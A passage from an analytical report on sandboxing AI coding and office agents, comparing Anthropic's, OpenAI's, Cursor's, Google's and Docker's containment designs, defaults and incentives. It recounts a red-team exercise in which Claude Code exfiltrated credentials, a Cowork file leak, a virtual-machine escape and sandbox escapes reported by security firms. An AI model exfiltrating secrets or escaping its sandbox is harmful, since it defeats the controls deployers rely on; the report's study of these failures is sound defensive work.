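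Enforcement still happens in the kernel. *WESP* (DbgMan, 2026), a pseudonymous researcher's analysis of the software, describes a Microsoft driver that enforces rules supplied by security products and checks which products may connect. The outside company still writes the rules, but Microsoft takes over much of the enforcement. A mistake in the rules should be less likely to crash the computer, and Windows can recover if a rule or a product causes problems during startup.

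Microsoft lists eight products that will adopt the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to start by the end of 2026, and the others, including CrowdStrike's Falcon and Microsoft's Defender, in the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has, so the move is only partial.

The platform also gives Microsoft more say over its rivals' products. Microsoft sells its own security software, Defender, and *IDC MarketScape names Microsoft a Leader* (Lefferts, 2026) advertises Defender's high standing among endpoint products for large companies. If a competitor invents a way to detect attacks that depends on an event the platform doesn't report, it has to persuade Microsoft to add that event or keep using its own driver. If Microsoft closed the kernel to its rivals, their products could do only what Microsoft's interfaces allowed.

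The Microsoft Virus Initiative, the company's programme for antivirus makers, is an example of the terms a platform owner can set. Microsoft does not accept every applicant. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and a licence, and an outside laboratory must certify their product every year. They must also release updates gradually, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). These conditions are sensible, and gradual release might have kept the 2024 outage small, but it is odd for a company to decide which of its competitors qualify.

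Dozens of security companies commented on Microsoft's design, and a Microsoft executive said that participation "has to be equal and transparent", according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. Cimpanu describes the rivals' involvement as Microsoft's way of avoiding accusations that it favours Defender. Defender's own move to the platform is better evidence of fairness than the consultation, but Defender would still have an unfair advantage if it kept any kernel access that its rivals lose.

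### From Windows to agents

An independent supplier of agent sandboxes starts in a stronger position than Symantec did. Antivirus software runs inside the platform owner's product, whereas a sandbox goes around the agent and depends mainly on the operating system and the processor. If our online shop runs its coding agent in a microVM on its own server, the agent's developer can't easily interfere. The supplier depends more on the developer if it wants to know which tool the agent is calling, because that information is in the harness, which the developer can change with any update. If the agent runs in the developer's own cloud, the developer owns the platform and decides whether to allow an outside sandbox. On a customer's own laptop, endpoint security tools can't inspect the inside of the virtual machines that some agents use.

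Independent containment therefore needs a stable interface. The 2009 undertaking suggests that a developer should document and open to others any interface that its own sandbox uses. The developer could still close an interface that proved dangerous, as long as it also stopped using that interface in its own product. This rule would also help with the problem that PatchGuard raised, since a developer that keeps outside tools away from its harness may be both protecting users and weakening a competitor. Outsiders could check whether the developer accepts the same restriction instead of guessing at its motives.

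The outage is a warning to independent suppliers. CrowdStrike was independent of Microsoft, and its customers had chosen it, but its software had such deep access to Windows that one bad file crashed millions of computers. A sandbox supplier can usually avoid that risk, since a fault inside a microVM should end one agent's session and leave the host running. But while everyone noticed the CrowdStrike fault within hours, if an update to a sandbox's network rules let agents connect to any server, the agents would keep working and people might not notice for months. Staged releases help less with this kind of fault unless someone also tests that the sandbox still blocks what it should.

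Containment for AI agents has to limit actions that the agent itself chooses, whereas endpoint products for Windows mostly fought malware written by strangers, which Microsoft also wanted to stop. Windows looks better when Falcon blocks a virus, but strict limits can make an agent look worse. The case for an outside supplier is therefore stronger for agents than it was for Windows.

Antivirus companies could collect and study viruses without Microsoft's help. A sandbox supplier can test an agent that is already on sale, but it can't study a model that a laboratory hasn't released. To know what a sandbox for that model has to withstand, the supplier would have to rely on what the laboratory chose to tell it.

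## Anthropic's containment for Claude Code and Cowork

Anthropic can test its models before anyone else sees them, so when it builds a sandbox it doesn't have to rely on another company's description of the agent. It also writes the harness and, for some products, owns the computers on which the agent works. In May 2026 Anthropic published an account of how it contains Claude in claude.ai (its chat service), Claude Code, and Cowork (an agent for general office work). The account is useful because it covers failures as well as designs, although Anthropic chose which failures to include. It does not cover outside test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models in such environments got into the real systems of three organisations.

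Claude Code and Cowork have different containment designs, mainly because their users differ in how well they can judge what an agent is about to do. A programmer can usually read a shell command before approving it, but a bookkeeper can't and shouldn't have to.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code on the user's computer | Cowork's original design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | Container on Anthropic's servers | The user's own operating system | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
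| What that code can reach | Temporary files for one session | Nearly all files to read, the project folder to write; no network unless someone allows it | Folders the user has attached; approved network addresses |
| Main parts from others | gVisor | Apple's Seatbelt, bubblewrap | Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors, Linux |
| Main parts from Anthropic | Network set-up, software that manages the containers | Default policy, permission prompts, code that applies the sandbox | Network filter, desktop app, configuration of the virtual machine |

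### A container on Anthropic's servers

If someone asks claude.ai for a chart of last year's sales, Claude writes a short program and runs it in a gVisor container. The container's files last only for that session, and none of the code runs on the user's computer. A hijacked agent could do very little damage there, but the agent is also of limited use as an assistant because it can't keep files or open the user's folders.

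The danger in this design is mostly to Anthropic's own servers and to other customers whose containers run on them. So most of the work before launch was ordinary security engineering, such as network configuration and logins between internal services. Anthropic has a reason to do that work well, since a failure would damage its own systems.

gVisor comes from Google, which competes with Anthropic. OpenAI uses it too, according to a report in The New Stack that Owen (2026), in *What Google giving away gVisor means for AI sandboxes*, summarises. The same report has Google giving the project away, though Owen could not establish who will look after it. Anyone can read gVisor's code, so Anthropic doesn't depend on Google's goodwill to use it. But a serious flaw in gVisor could affect customers of both AI companies at once, which is the kind of shared machinery that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted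 designers to minimise.

### A sandbox on the programmer's computer

Claude Code began with no sandbox. It could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users soon approved almost every request, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox in which commands can run without a prompt. The harness runs outside the sandbox and decides whether to apply it to each command. A command can therefore run without the sandbox's limits if a planted instruction is persuasive enough or a tired user approves it.

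Coverage also depends on the operating system. The built-in sandbox works on Windows only inside the Linux environment that Windows offers. In the version of Claude that Anthropic sells to US government agencies, shell commands in coding sessions on Windows run directly on the machine, and the agency's lists of permitted folders and network addresses don't confine them. On macOS and Linux the sandbox does apply those lists. However, Anthropic's documentation notes that the sandbox "limits Claude, not a user who chooses to loosen it," and users can exempt particular commands or let commands reach more files.

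The best evidence that limits of this kind matter comes from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful task, and Claude sent secret credentials out of the company in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards in the model are designed to detect actions the user didn't intend, but the user had typed this request, so nothing looked unusual. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

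Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have helped. Its default policy limits only network connections, because it allows broad read access that includes folders where programmers commonly keep credentials.

### A virtual machine for office workers

Cowork's first design ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel, files and list of running programs. The virtual machine used Apple's Virtualization framework on a Mac and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. If a bookkeeper at the online shop attached the folder of invoices, the agent could see only that folder and Claude's settings folder on the laptop. The bookkeeper's passwords stayed in the laptop's password store. Cowork could also mount a folder as read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them.

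Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in this design. It enforces two from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent took full control of the machine. It deliberately kept the other four simple. The agent loop, the core of the harness, also ran inside the virtual machine. Unlike in Claude Code, no program outside the boundary had the authority to make an exception. By Anderson's standard, this was the strongest of the three designs because the agent could not bypass the checkpoint.

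Running the agent loop inside the virtual machine was also unreliable, since any fault during startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the loop out to the user's computer and left only code execution inside, so Claude could still talk to the user and help diagnose the fault. Anthropic also moved out the connectors that run on the user's computer, partly because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and some needed to work with other local programs.

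Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls whatever code the agent runs. The virtual machine does control the code, but the agent can do a lot without running any. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent's file tools, web fetches and local connectors now run directly on the computer in local sessions, under permission rules in the desktop app. This makes the app part of the security system. If the virtual machine won't start, Cowork keeps using files and the web without it. Under the old design the agent would have stopped, which is safer, though annoying for the bookkeeper.

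Anthropic has since moved the virtual machine to its own servers for new Cowork tasks on the Pro and Max plans, which it sells to individuals. The change applies from 6 October 2026. *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* (Legouge, 2026) reports that those plans no longer offer the option to work only on the user's computer. Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg explained the move in a post that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*. He said users disliked that the local machine took up disk space, drained the battery and reduced speed, and that work stopped when they closed the laptop.

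The cloud version is stronger in some ways. Each session gets a new sandbox, which Anthropic destroys afterwards. The sandbox can't reach private networks, and all its outgoing traffic passes through an external proxy that the agent can't reconfigure. When the agent needs an invoice from the laptop, it has to request it through the desktop app, which shares only files in folders the bookkeeper has connected. But the invoice then goes to Anthropic's servers for processing, and the bookkeeper can't put a different sandbox around the agent. Larger customers can turn cloud sessions off and keep the desktop version.

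Anthropic had a plausible reason for each of these changes and did not need a customer's agreement to make any of them. A company that assessed and approved the original version of Cowork would have approved a boundary that Anthropic later changed twice.

### What the developer knows

An ordinary network filter checks where a connection is going. Anthropic can also write rules based on who started the session, which folders that person attached and which tool the model has requested. For example, when a cloud session requests a file on the bookkeeper's laptop, the software checks the request against that person's permissions. If the agent needs to search the shop's email, Anthropic's servers make the call, and the key to the mailbox never enters the sandbox.

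Anthropic can also use a small, fast model to inspect what a tool returns before the agent reads it. This slows the agent down, but Anthropic prefers it to checking logs later. The log would show only a successful, authorised call if malicious instructions on a web page caused the agent to leak data through a tool it is allowed to use.

The repair of a leak in Cowork is the best example of how this knowledge helps. Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's own service, so its network filter had to allow that address. An outsider reported that files from a user's workspace could pass through the approved address into a stranger's Anthropic account. Blocking the address would have disabled the product. A check on Anthropic's servers wouldn't have worked either, because Cowork's requests look the same there as any other customer's.

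Anthropic instead put a new proxy inside the virtual machine. It forwards a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the token Anthropic issued to that session. The proxy has to be inside because the origin of a request is clear only there. This placement is a weakness by Anderson's standard, since a checkpoint should be out of reach of the agent's code, which also runs inside the virtual machine.

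A supplier that filters by destination alone could not have made this repair, because it would have needed to know that one address serves many accounts and which token belonged to the session. But Anthropic could pass both of these fairly small facts to an outside supplier through a documented interface, and the supplier's proxy could then make the same check.

Anthropic already shares more than that with customers who run their own sandboxes. Red Hat, which sells Linux and related software to businesses, has connected a sandbox called OpenShell to Anthropic's hosted agent service. A worker program inside OpenShell collects each session from Anthropic's queue, carries out the agent's requests to run commands or read and edit files, and sends back the results. OpenShell applies its own policy throughout. Red Hat is describing its own product and gives no evidence on how well the sandbox resists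 attack, but its account shows that an outsider's sandbox can receive the individual tool calls.

Deep integration is therefore a good reason to involve the developer in containment, but a weaker reason for the developer to build all of it. How much weaker depends on the developer, because an outside supplier could match Anthropic's repair only if Anthropic documented the session token and warned the supplier before changing it. Even a willing developer may find that hard to promise early in a product's life, when the design changes every few months.

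### The weakest parts were Anthropic's own

Anthropic concluded from these products that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". In the incidents it describes, gVisor, the hypervisors and seccomp (Linux's filter on system calls) all held, but a network filter that Anthropic had written failed in the Cowork leak. Outsiders also reported flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, and three of these let code run before the user had agreed to anything. The fault was in Anthropic's own start-up sequence, and the company fixed it by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before acting on a project's settings.

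The parts that held, gVisor and the hypervisors, were dependable because skilled attackers had been trying to break them for years and their maintainers had fixed what the attackers found, not because they came from other organisations. A filter from an independent sandbox company founded last year would be as untested as Anthropic's.

An outside product might not have prevented the Cowork leak. The filter checked the destination, as designed, and the destination was on the approved list. The mistake was in the policy, or in how people understood it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), approving a domain grants access to every function that someone can reach through it. A customer with an independent filter would also have had to approve Anthropic's address, and would probably have known less than Anthropic about the functions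 available there.

The resulting advice, which applies equally to developers and independent suppliers, is to use a few old, widely attacked components and write as little code as possible around them. The evidence is one company's reading of a handful of incidents, and its reviewers had concentrated on the newer parts, where they were more likely to find problems.

A later test complicates the claim that established components held. In July 2026 the security firm Accomplish AI reported that Cowork's agent had escaped the local virtual machine on a Mac and could read and change files outside its folder, according to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*. The weakness was partly in Linux, an established component, and partly in how Anthropic had set up the virtual machine. Accomplish AI estimated that about half a million Mac users had potentially been exposed.

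Accomplish AI said Anthropic classed the report as "informative" and released no specific patch, though by then the latest version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. That protected people who moved to the cloud, but those still working locally had to take extra precautions. A mature component also needs upkeep, and Anthropic was best placed to update the Linux inside the virtual machine because it shipped that machine to users' computers. An independent supplier would have the same responsibility, but it might find it harder to treat such a report as merely informative, because a company that sells only isolation has no other product to move its customers to.

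### What a company's security team can see

When businesses assessed Cowork, their security teams asked why their endpoint security products couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. The products detected only a single process, not the files Claude opened or the programs it started.

Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it admits isn't the same as live monitoring. In June 2026 Anthropic told customers that Cowork activity did not appear in its audit logs, its data exports or its Compliance API, which businesses use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. By October the Compliance API covered Cowork. Endpoint tools still can't monitor activity inside the local virtual machine, and they can't monitor cloud sessions at all, because those don't run on the customer's computers.

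Some of this loss comes with any virtual machine, whoever supplies it. If the shop ran its agent in a microVM from Docker, the endpoint product on the laptop would be equally unable to monitor it. But a deployer that builds its own virtual machine can install its own monitoring inside. With Cowork, the shop relies largely on records that Anthropic's software produces. If a fault in that software let the agent reach a file it shouldn't, the same fault might keep the event out of the log, and the shop would have no second record to check the log against.

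More visibility for the customer can also mean less privacy for the user, and Anthropic has not settled on one balance between them. In the version for US government agencies, conversations stay on the user's computer and the Compliance API never records tool calls. An agency that wants to monitor the agent can use its own network proxy, which shows traffic but not the agent's intentions, or have the app send details of each tool call to a collector that the agency runs. It can't place its own inspection point between the app and the model. This limit is probably acceptable to an agency, but the agency has to know about it before it buys. Anthropic advises businesses whose compliance rules depend on endpoint monitoring to consider that before they introduce Cowork.

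### What open source adds

Anthropic has released the code of Claude Code's sandbox as a separate program, the Sandbox Runtime, and says this makes the boundary auditable. The program can also sandbox other software. When a programmer runs all of Claude Code inside it, the limits also cover the built-in file tools and the connectors, which the ordinary sandbox leaves out. Anthropic still describes the runtime as a beta research preview and warns that its settings format may change.

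Publishing the code has led to some outside checking. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records that an outside developer found the runtime did not properly enforce its network limits under one configuration, and that Anthropic fixed the fault. *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, from the software project Grida, explains that Grida audited one release and chose the runtime as its reference sandbox on macOS and Linux. It assessed the unfinished Windows version separately. Grida would have had much less to examine in a closed product.

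Open code also makes the mechanism easier to replace. Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, has written a sandbox called Landstrip that accepts policies in the same format as Anthropic's runtime but enforces them with its own code, on Windows as well as macOS and Linux. Sakkinen argues that an agent and its sandbox should be separate programs so that they don't share weaknesses. A deployer could in principle keep a policy written for Claude Code and replace the program that enforces it, which is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for dissatisfied users.

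Although anyone can audit the runtime's code, nobody has a duty to, and the network fault was there until a volunteer happened to report it. Readers also need to know what the code is supposed to do. Willison often complains that sandboxing products, whoever supplies them, are rarely documented in detail, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. But Willison called Anthropic's May account "fantastic" and decided, after reading it, that the runtime was mature enough to try properly. So on documentation, at least, a developer did better than much of the specialist market. Demand for alternatives remained, since Willison released three prototype sandboxes for Claude Code and other agents that November, in *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026).

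The open runtime covers only one of the three designs. Customers can request a more detailed description of Cowork's architecture through Anthropic's Trust Center. Pluto Security studied Cowork's local virtual machine without such help, by examining its disk image and log files, and concluded that the machine's outer boundary provided nearly all of the protection. That fits Anthropic's statement that it had kept the inner layers simple.

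Pluto could do this because the virtual machine was on a computer it controlled. Now that Cowork runs mostly in the cloud, outsiders can still test how a session behaves, but they have no disk image to take apart and can't tell when Anthropic changes the system behind the session. Anthropic warns its customers about this problem with other companies' tools. It says users can audit a tool on their computer because they can read the code and pin the version, whereas a remote tool can change at any time after they approve it. The same warning applies to a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, so its users need either a way to test it repeatedly or an independent party with access to its internals.

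## Default settings in coding agents and the incentives behind them

A coding agent runs under the policy its developer chose unless the user changes that policy. Users can usually do so, but only if they know it exists and think changing it is worth the trouble. A company that competes on how smoothly its agent works therefore also decides, for many customers, how much damage the agent could do.

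### What the agents do on first use

Suppose the programmer at the online shop tries four agents on the checkout bug without touching any settings.

By default, OpenAI's Codex sets the strictest limits on commands. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs them in an operating-system sandbox that normally lets them write only to the project folder and temporary folders, with network access off. Codex asks the programmer before editing files elsewhere or using the network. It recommends read-only access for folders without version control, where the agent's changes are harder to undo.

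Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in this mode a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. The built-in sandbox is separate and needs some set-up, though Anthropic describes the effort as minimal on a Mac. A programmer who skips the sandbox relies on a model's judgement of each action, with no hard limit on what a command can reach.

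Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses both a sandbox and a classifier. The company renamed it Grok Build on 30 November 2026 but kept the agent's harness (Bonifacic 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the recommended default since May has been Auto-review, which runs shell commands in the sandbox when it can and sends riskier actions to the classifier. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can retry it outside if the classifier allows it.

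Google's Antigravity CLI, a command-line agent, relies on the user to approve its actions. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows the agent with its sandbox turned off, asking before it runs a command or changes a file unless the user has already approved that kind of action.

| Product and date of documentation | Is the sandbox on? | Is the network open to commands? | Who reviews riskier actions? | Can the user loosen the limits? | Can an administrator lock them? |
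|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | No; optional | Unfiltered unless the sandbox is on | Classifier | Yes | Yes; can require the sandbox or turn off auto mode |
| Codex, June 2026 | Yes | No | User | Yes, including removing the sandbox | Yes; can restrict which sandbox and approval modes users may choose |
| Antigravity CLI, personal account, September 2026 | No | Unfiltered | User | Yes, including skipping all approvals | Not on a personal account |
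| Antigravity, business account, late 2026 | No | Unfiltered | Nobody, for shell commands | Only where the administrator allows it | Yes |
| Cursor, November 2026 | Yes, for shell commands where possible | To a built-in list of sites | Classifier | Yes | Yes |

In the business version of Antigravity, terminal commands default to "Always proceed" and the sandbox defaults to "Disabled", according to Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*. If an administrator changes nothing, a company's programmers get looser command settings than a hobbyist who follows Google's tutorial. The same page recommends that administrators require either review or a sandbox, which is stricter than the default.

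No product is strictest on everything. By default, both versions of Antigravity deny the agent access to files outside its working folders, whereas Cursor lets its agent read files elsewhere on the computer without asking. Cursor added a stricter option for reading files in October 2026 but left it off by default.

A "limited" network can also mean different things in different products. Codex would have to ask before downloading the package for the checkout fix, while Cursor would download it without asking because its built-in list of approved addresses covers the common package registries. That list also includes GitHub, google.com and several cloud-storage services, which do far more than supply packages. Approving an address approves everything an agent can do there, as the leak in Cowork showed.

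The companies' cloud versions differ too. Codex has network access while it installs the packages the customer has specified, then normally works offline. This works well as long as the customer knows in advance which packages the job needs. Before the agent starts, OpenAI also removes any secrets the customer has configured. Claude Code's cloud sessions can instead reach a list of trusted sites throughout. Cursor's cloud agents each get their own machine and never ask for approval.

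### Who can change the limits

All four products let an individual user loosen the limits. OpenAI and Google both put the word "dangerously" in the name of an option that removes approval prompts, which is a clear warning. But Google's tutorial, which is meant for beginners as well as experts, includes an exercise in which the reader tries the option.

Cursor also lets whoever writes a project help set the policy. According to its *sandbox.json reference*, a settings file inside a project can add approved network addresses for anyone who opens the project, but a list supplied by a company's administrator replaces the others. The sandbox stops commands from editing its own settings files, in line with Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement. But Cursor says the easiest way to write instructions for the classifier is to ask the agent to do it. Clark and Wilson would have objected, because the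 agent is then drafting the rules for its own reviewer, even if the user asked it to.

Administrators can protect a company against later changes by the developer as well as against its own staff. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, once an administrator lists the permission profiles users may choose, Codex refuses every other profile, including any OpenAI adds in future versions. A similar rule would have helped a customer who had approved an early version of Cowork.

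### Approval fatigue

Until 2026, coding agents usually asked users to approve their actions by default. Claude Code users approved about 93% of these prompts. Within weeks of launch, Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which users become less attentive because they get too many prompts.

Most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. The fall in attention is more worrying. A programmer who gets 50 prompts in a morning and approves 93% of them will refuse three or four, and has to notice which ones to refuse.

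Anthropic's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, which would reduce those 50 to eight. The remaining prompts should matter more, since the agent mostly has to ask only when it wants to go beyond the sandbox. But the figure doesn't measure safety, and Anthropic did not report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully or whether their agents did less damage.

Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often. They seem to stop checking each action and instead intervene when the agent goes off course. Anthropic regards this as fallible too, because the user has to notice the problem in time, which becomes harder as the agent's commands grow more ambitious or several agents work at once. Cautious people may also have given up on the product early, in which case experience explains less of the difference.

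Anthropic's defaults have moved in the same direction. In March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called asking about every file change and shell command "a safe default". By the end of October, the company was making auto mode the default for most individual and team customers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says auto mode's classifier caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests.

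That is plausible, but it is easy to do better than people who approve nearly every prompt, and the classifier still has a 17% miss rate. It also wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Cursor has its own classifier, and its *Auto-review Run Mode* describes the mode as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", while Cursor's documentation calls it the safest useful set-up for most people. These descriptions could both be right if the realistic alternative is a tired user approving prompts.

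Cursor's classifier does have the advantage of running on a small model from Google, with one from Anthropic as a substitute. If a programmer's agent uses another company's model, input that misleads the agent may not mislead the classifier.

### How a sandbox helps sales

Without a sandbox, a cautious developer has to make its agent keep asking for approval, and a programmer who has to answer 50 prompts can't leave the agent to work alone. People who worry about developer-built containment usually fear that a company selling an agent will make the limits too weak, and they overlook this problem.

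A sandbox lets the developer remove many of those prompts. When Cursor introduced its sandbox, *Agent Sandboxing* said the sandbox would keep the existing level of security while reducing the number of interactions each task required. In a single sentence, Anthropic's announcement of auto mode as the default likewise promised longer autonomous work and better detection of dangerous commands.

Independent suppliers make much the same pitch. In *Docker Sandboxes: Run Agents in YOLO Mode, Safely*, Docker (2026) says that programmers who use agents merge about 60% more changes into their shared code, but that these gains depend on letting the agent run without stopping for permission, which programmers call YOLO mode. Docker therefore puts the limits outside the agent, and advertises the convenience of this at least as much as the protection.

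So a developer often has a commercial reason to build a sandbox. The conflict of interest is mainly over how strict to make it, because a strict sandbox causes annoyances of its own. In *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained about commands that failed in the sandbox. The reply acknowledged that the agent doesn't always retry with full permissions after the user accepts a command, and suggested a setting that restores the older system of pre-approved commands. The blogger DeepakNess turned on Antigravity's sandbox, found it "annoying as hell" because it kept prompting for the same repair, and turned it off.

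These are only anecdotes, but they show why friction influences design so much. Users notice it on the first day and complain, but most will never see the harm a strict setting prevents.

Companies can also nudge users towards fewer prompts. In *Run mode not respected*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a user who had chosen the stricter Allowlist mode objected to a box labelled "Enable Auto-review" on the approval prompt. The box was already ticked, so approving one command also changed the mode for all later ones. Cursor conceded that the prompt didn't make consent clear enough and explained how to switch back. It also pointed out that Auto-review still sends unknown or risky commands through other checks.

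### A model of the incentive

A small model makes this conflict easier to reason about. Every setting has a friction cost, which is the time and patience it takes from users. It also has an expected harm, which is the damage the agent might do multiplied by the chance that it does. A supplier bears only part of each. Friction costs it customers, and some of the harm comes back to it through lost business or legal claims, but deployers and injured outsiders bear the rest. The supplier chooses the setting with the lowest value of

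(*f* × friction) + (*h* × expected harm)

where *f* is the supplier's share of the friction cost and *h* is its share of the expected harm. For society as a whole, both shares are 1.

The figures in this example are invented. The developer bears only 20% of the harm but all of the friction, because an annoyed user blames the agent and can switch to a rival. The outside supplier also bears 20% of the harm, but only 10% of the friction.

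| Setting | Friction | Expected harm | Cost to society | Cost to the developer | Cost to the outside supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Middle | 20 | 40 | **60** | 28 | 10 |
| Sealed | 50 | 20 | 70 | 54 | **9** |

The middle setting is best for society. The developer chooses the open setting, where its loss is 20, because moving to the middle would add 20 in friction and reduce the harm it bears by only 12. The outside supplier chooses the sealed setting because it bears little of the friction. Compared with the middle setting, the sealed one adds another 30 in friction for users and prevents only 20 in harm.

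The developer switches from the open setting to the middle one when its share of the harm, *h*, exceeds one third. The open setting costs it 100*h* and the middle one costs it 20 + 40*h*, and these are equal when *h* is one third. So a law that makes developers pay for more of the harm could change the default without making them pay for all of it.

The choice depends on the ratio of *h* to *f*. In this example, a supplier chooses the open setting if the ratio is below 1/3, the sealed setting if it is above 3/2, and the middle setting in between. The developer's ratio is 0.2 and the outside supplier's is 2, so the developer chooses the open setting and the outside supplier chooses the sealed one, while society would choose the middle one. The outside supplier is close to the cutoff, and would choose the middle setting if its share of the friction rose from 10% to above about 13%.

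Better engineering can have the same effect as a change in the law. If the friction of the middle setting fell from 20 to below 12, the developer would choose it even while bearing only 20% of the harm. A sandbox that removes prompts reduces this friction, which gives the company selling the agent a commercial reason to use one.

### How well the model fits

Codex doesn't fit the simple incentive argument, which predicts that a developer that bears little of the harm will leave its agent unrestricted. OpenAI turns the sandbox on and network access off by default. The default alone doesn't show why. OpenAI may expect a serious incident to damage its reputation considerably, or the sandbox may remove enough approval prompts to justify using it.

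OpenAI's own use of Codex fits better. When the agent works on OpenAI's systems, the company bears both the friction and most of the harm, so the model predicts a middle setting. *Running Codex safely* describes one. Staff must use the sandbox, and the network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The default for customers is stricter about the network, probably because OpenAI can list the sites its staff need but not those its customers need.

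The prediction about outside suppliers looks too strong. Docker's advertising suggests that the company worries a great deal about friction, presumably because programmers won't keep a sandbox that slows them down. A supplier's share of the friction may depend on who chooses the product. If a security department chooses it, programmers' complaints reach the supplier slowly, and the supplier bears only a small share. If programmers choose it themselves, the supplier's share may be nearly as large as that of the agent's developer.

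Competition can make default settings stricter or looser. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default and forbids network requests, which puts some pressure on rivals with looser settings. But few customers can compare two sandboxes, while most can easily tell which of two agents interrupts them more often. Companies will compete on strictness only if someone can judge it and tell customers. Reviewers such as Willison can do this, but he praised Anthropic for its good documentation, which a company could also write for a loose default.

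Large customers seem to get settings that their administrators can enforce more often than they get strict defaults. The command-line version of the coding agent Devin leaves its sandbox optional but lets an administrator require it for everyone. Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* says that users of Gemini CLI, one of Google's command-line agents, can't override an administrator's settings on their own machines. Anthropic promised to email the administrators of its largest customers before auto mode became their default. Docker's *Organization governance* offers company-wide rules only with a separate paid subscription.

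In the model's terms, a lock lets the customer choose instead of the supplier. A large company bears the friction for its programmers and much of the harm to its own systems, so it probably weighs the two more as society would than the developer does. The default then matters less, provided that someone at the company changes it. A company with two programmers and no administrator mostly gets whatever the developer chose. Locks also do little to protect outsiders, because the customer doesn't bear their losses.

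### How the companies responded to reported flaws

In July 2026 the security firm Pillar Security reported weaknesses in the containment of four coding tools from three companies: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The companies' responses are a small test of whether concern for reputation leads a developer to keep its sandbox secure.

According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Cursor patched a flaw with version 3.0.0, released before Pillar published its findings, and the flaw was listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed a flaw in Codex and paid Pillar a bounty. Google accepted both findings about Antigravity as valid and called one report "of exceptional quality", but it lowered their severity because it thought the flaws were hard to exploit, and it did not patch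 them. Pillar disagreed, arguing that an attack would need only conditions that programmers meet every day.

Two of the three companies behaved as a developer with a reputation to protect should. Google's decision may have been reasonable, since every software company must choose which flaws to fix first, and the flaws were not identical. It is also what the model predicts for a company that bears little of the harm. Antigravity's sandbox is off by default, so some users had less protection to lose, and a repair would have brought Google few new customers.

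Google rated the severity of flaws that it would have to pay to fix. Any sandbox supplier is in the same position when it receives a report, whether or not it also makes the agent. Customers who disagreed with Google's rating could stop using Antigravity or run it inside another company's sandbox, but they could not make Google fix the flaws.

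## Isolation products that work with any agent

A customer who distrusts an agent's built-in sandbox can run the whole agent inside another company's sandbox. Docker advertises "One sandbox for every coding agent", and its *Supported agents* lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which come from competing companies. gVisor can isolate almost any Linux program, including an agent. The chip company NVIDIA makes a newer product, OpenShell. All three work with agents from many makers, but they differ in where they put the boundary and how much of the policy they leave to the customer.

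### Docker's microVMs

Suppose the programmer at the online shop runs Claude Code in Docker's sandbox on a laptop. Docker starts a microVM and puts the entire agent, including the harness, inside it. The agent can act as administrator there, install packages and start its own containers. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the sandbox relies on the microVM's boundary rather than on restricting the agent inside it.

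The project folder is the main opening in that boundary. By default the agent edits the real folder, and some files there, such as build scripts, later run on the laptop with the programmer's permissions. Docker therefore recommends reviewing the agent's changes as if they came from an untrusted contributor. In the stricter "clone mode", the agent works on a private copy and the programmer decides which changes to bring back, but the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including any password files.

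Outgoing connections pass through a proxy on the laptop, outside the microVM. Docker's *Architecture* describes what happens when the agent calls a service that requires a key:

1. The agent writes its request with a placeholder instead of the key.
2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches the proxy.
3. The proxy checks whether the policy allows that destination.
4. If so, the proxy looks up the real key and substitutes it for the placeholder.
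5. The service's answer returns through the proxy, and the key stays on the laptop.

Because the check comes first, a request to an unapproved site never carries the key. But connectors that run as local programs stay outside the microVM and have the user's permissions, much as in Cowork. By default, code in the sandbox can also use the laptop's SSH agent, a program that holds login keys, to sign requests, so a hijacked AI agent could use those keys even though it couldn't copy them.

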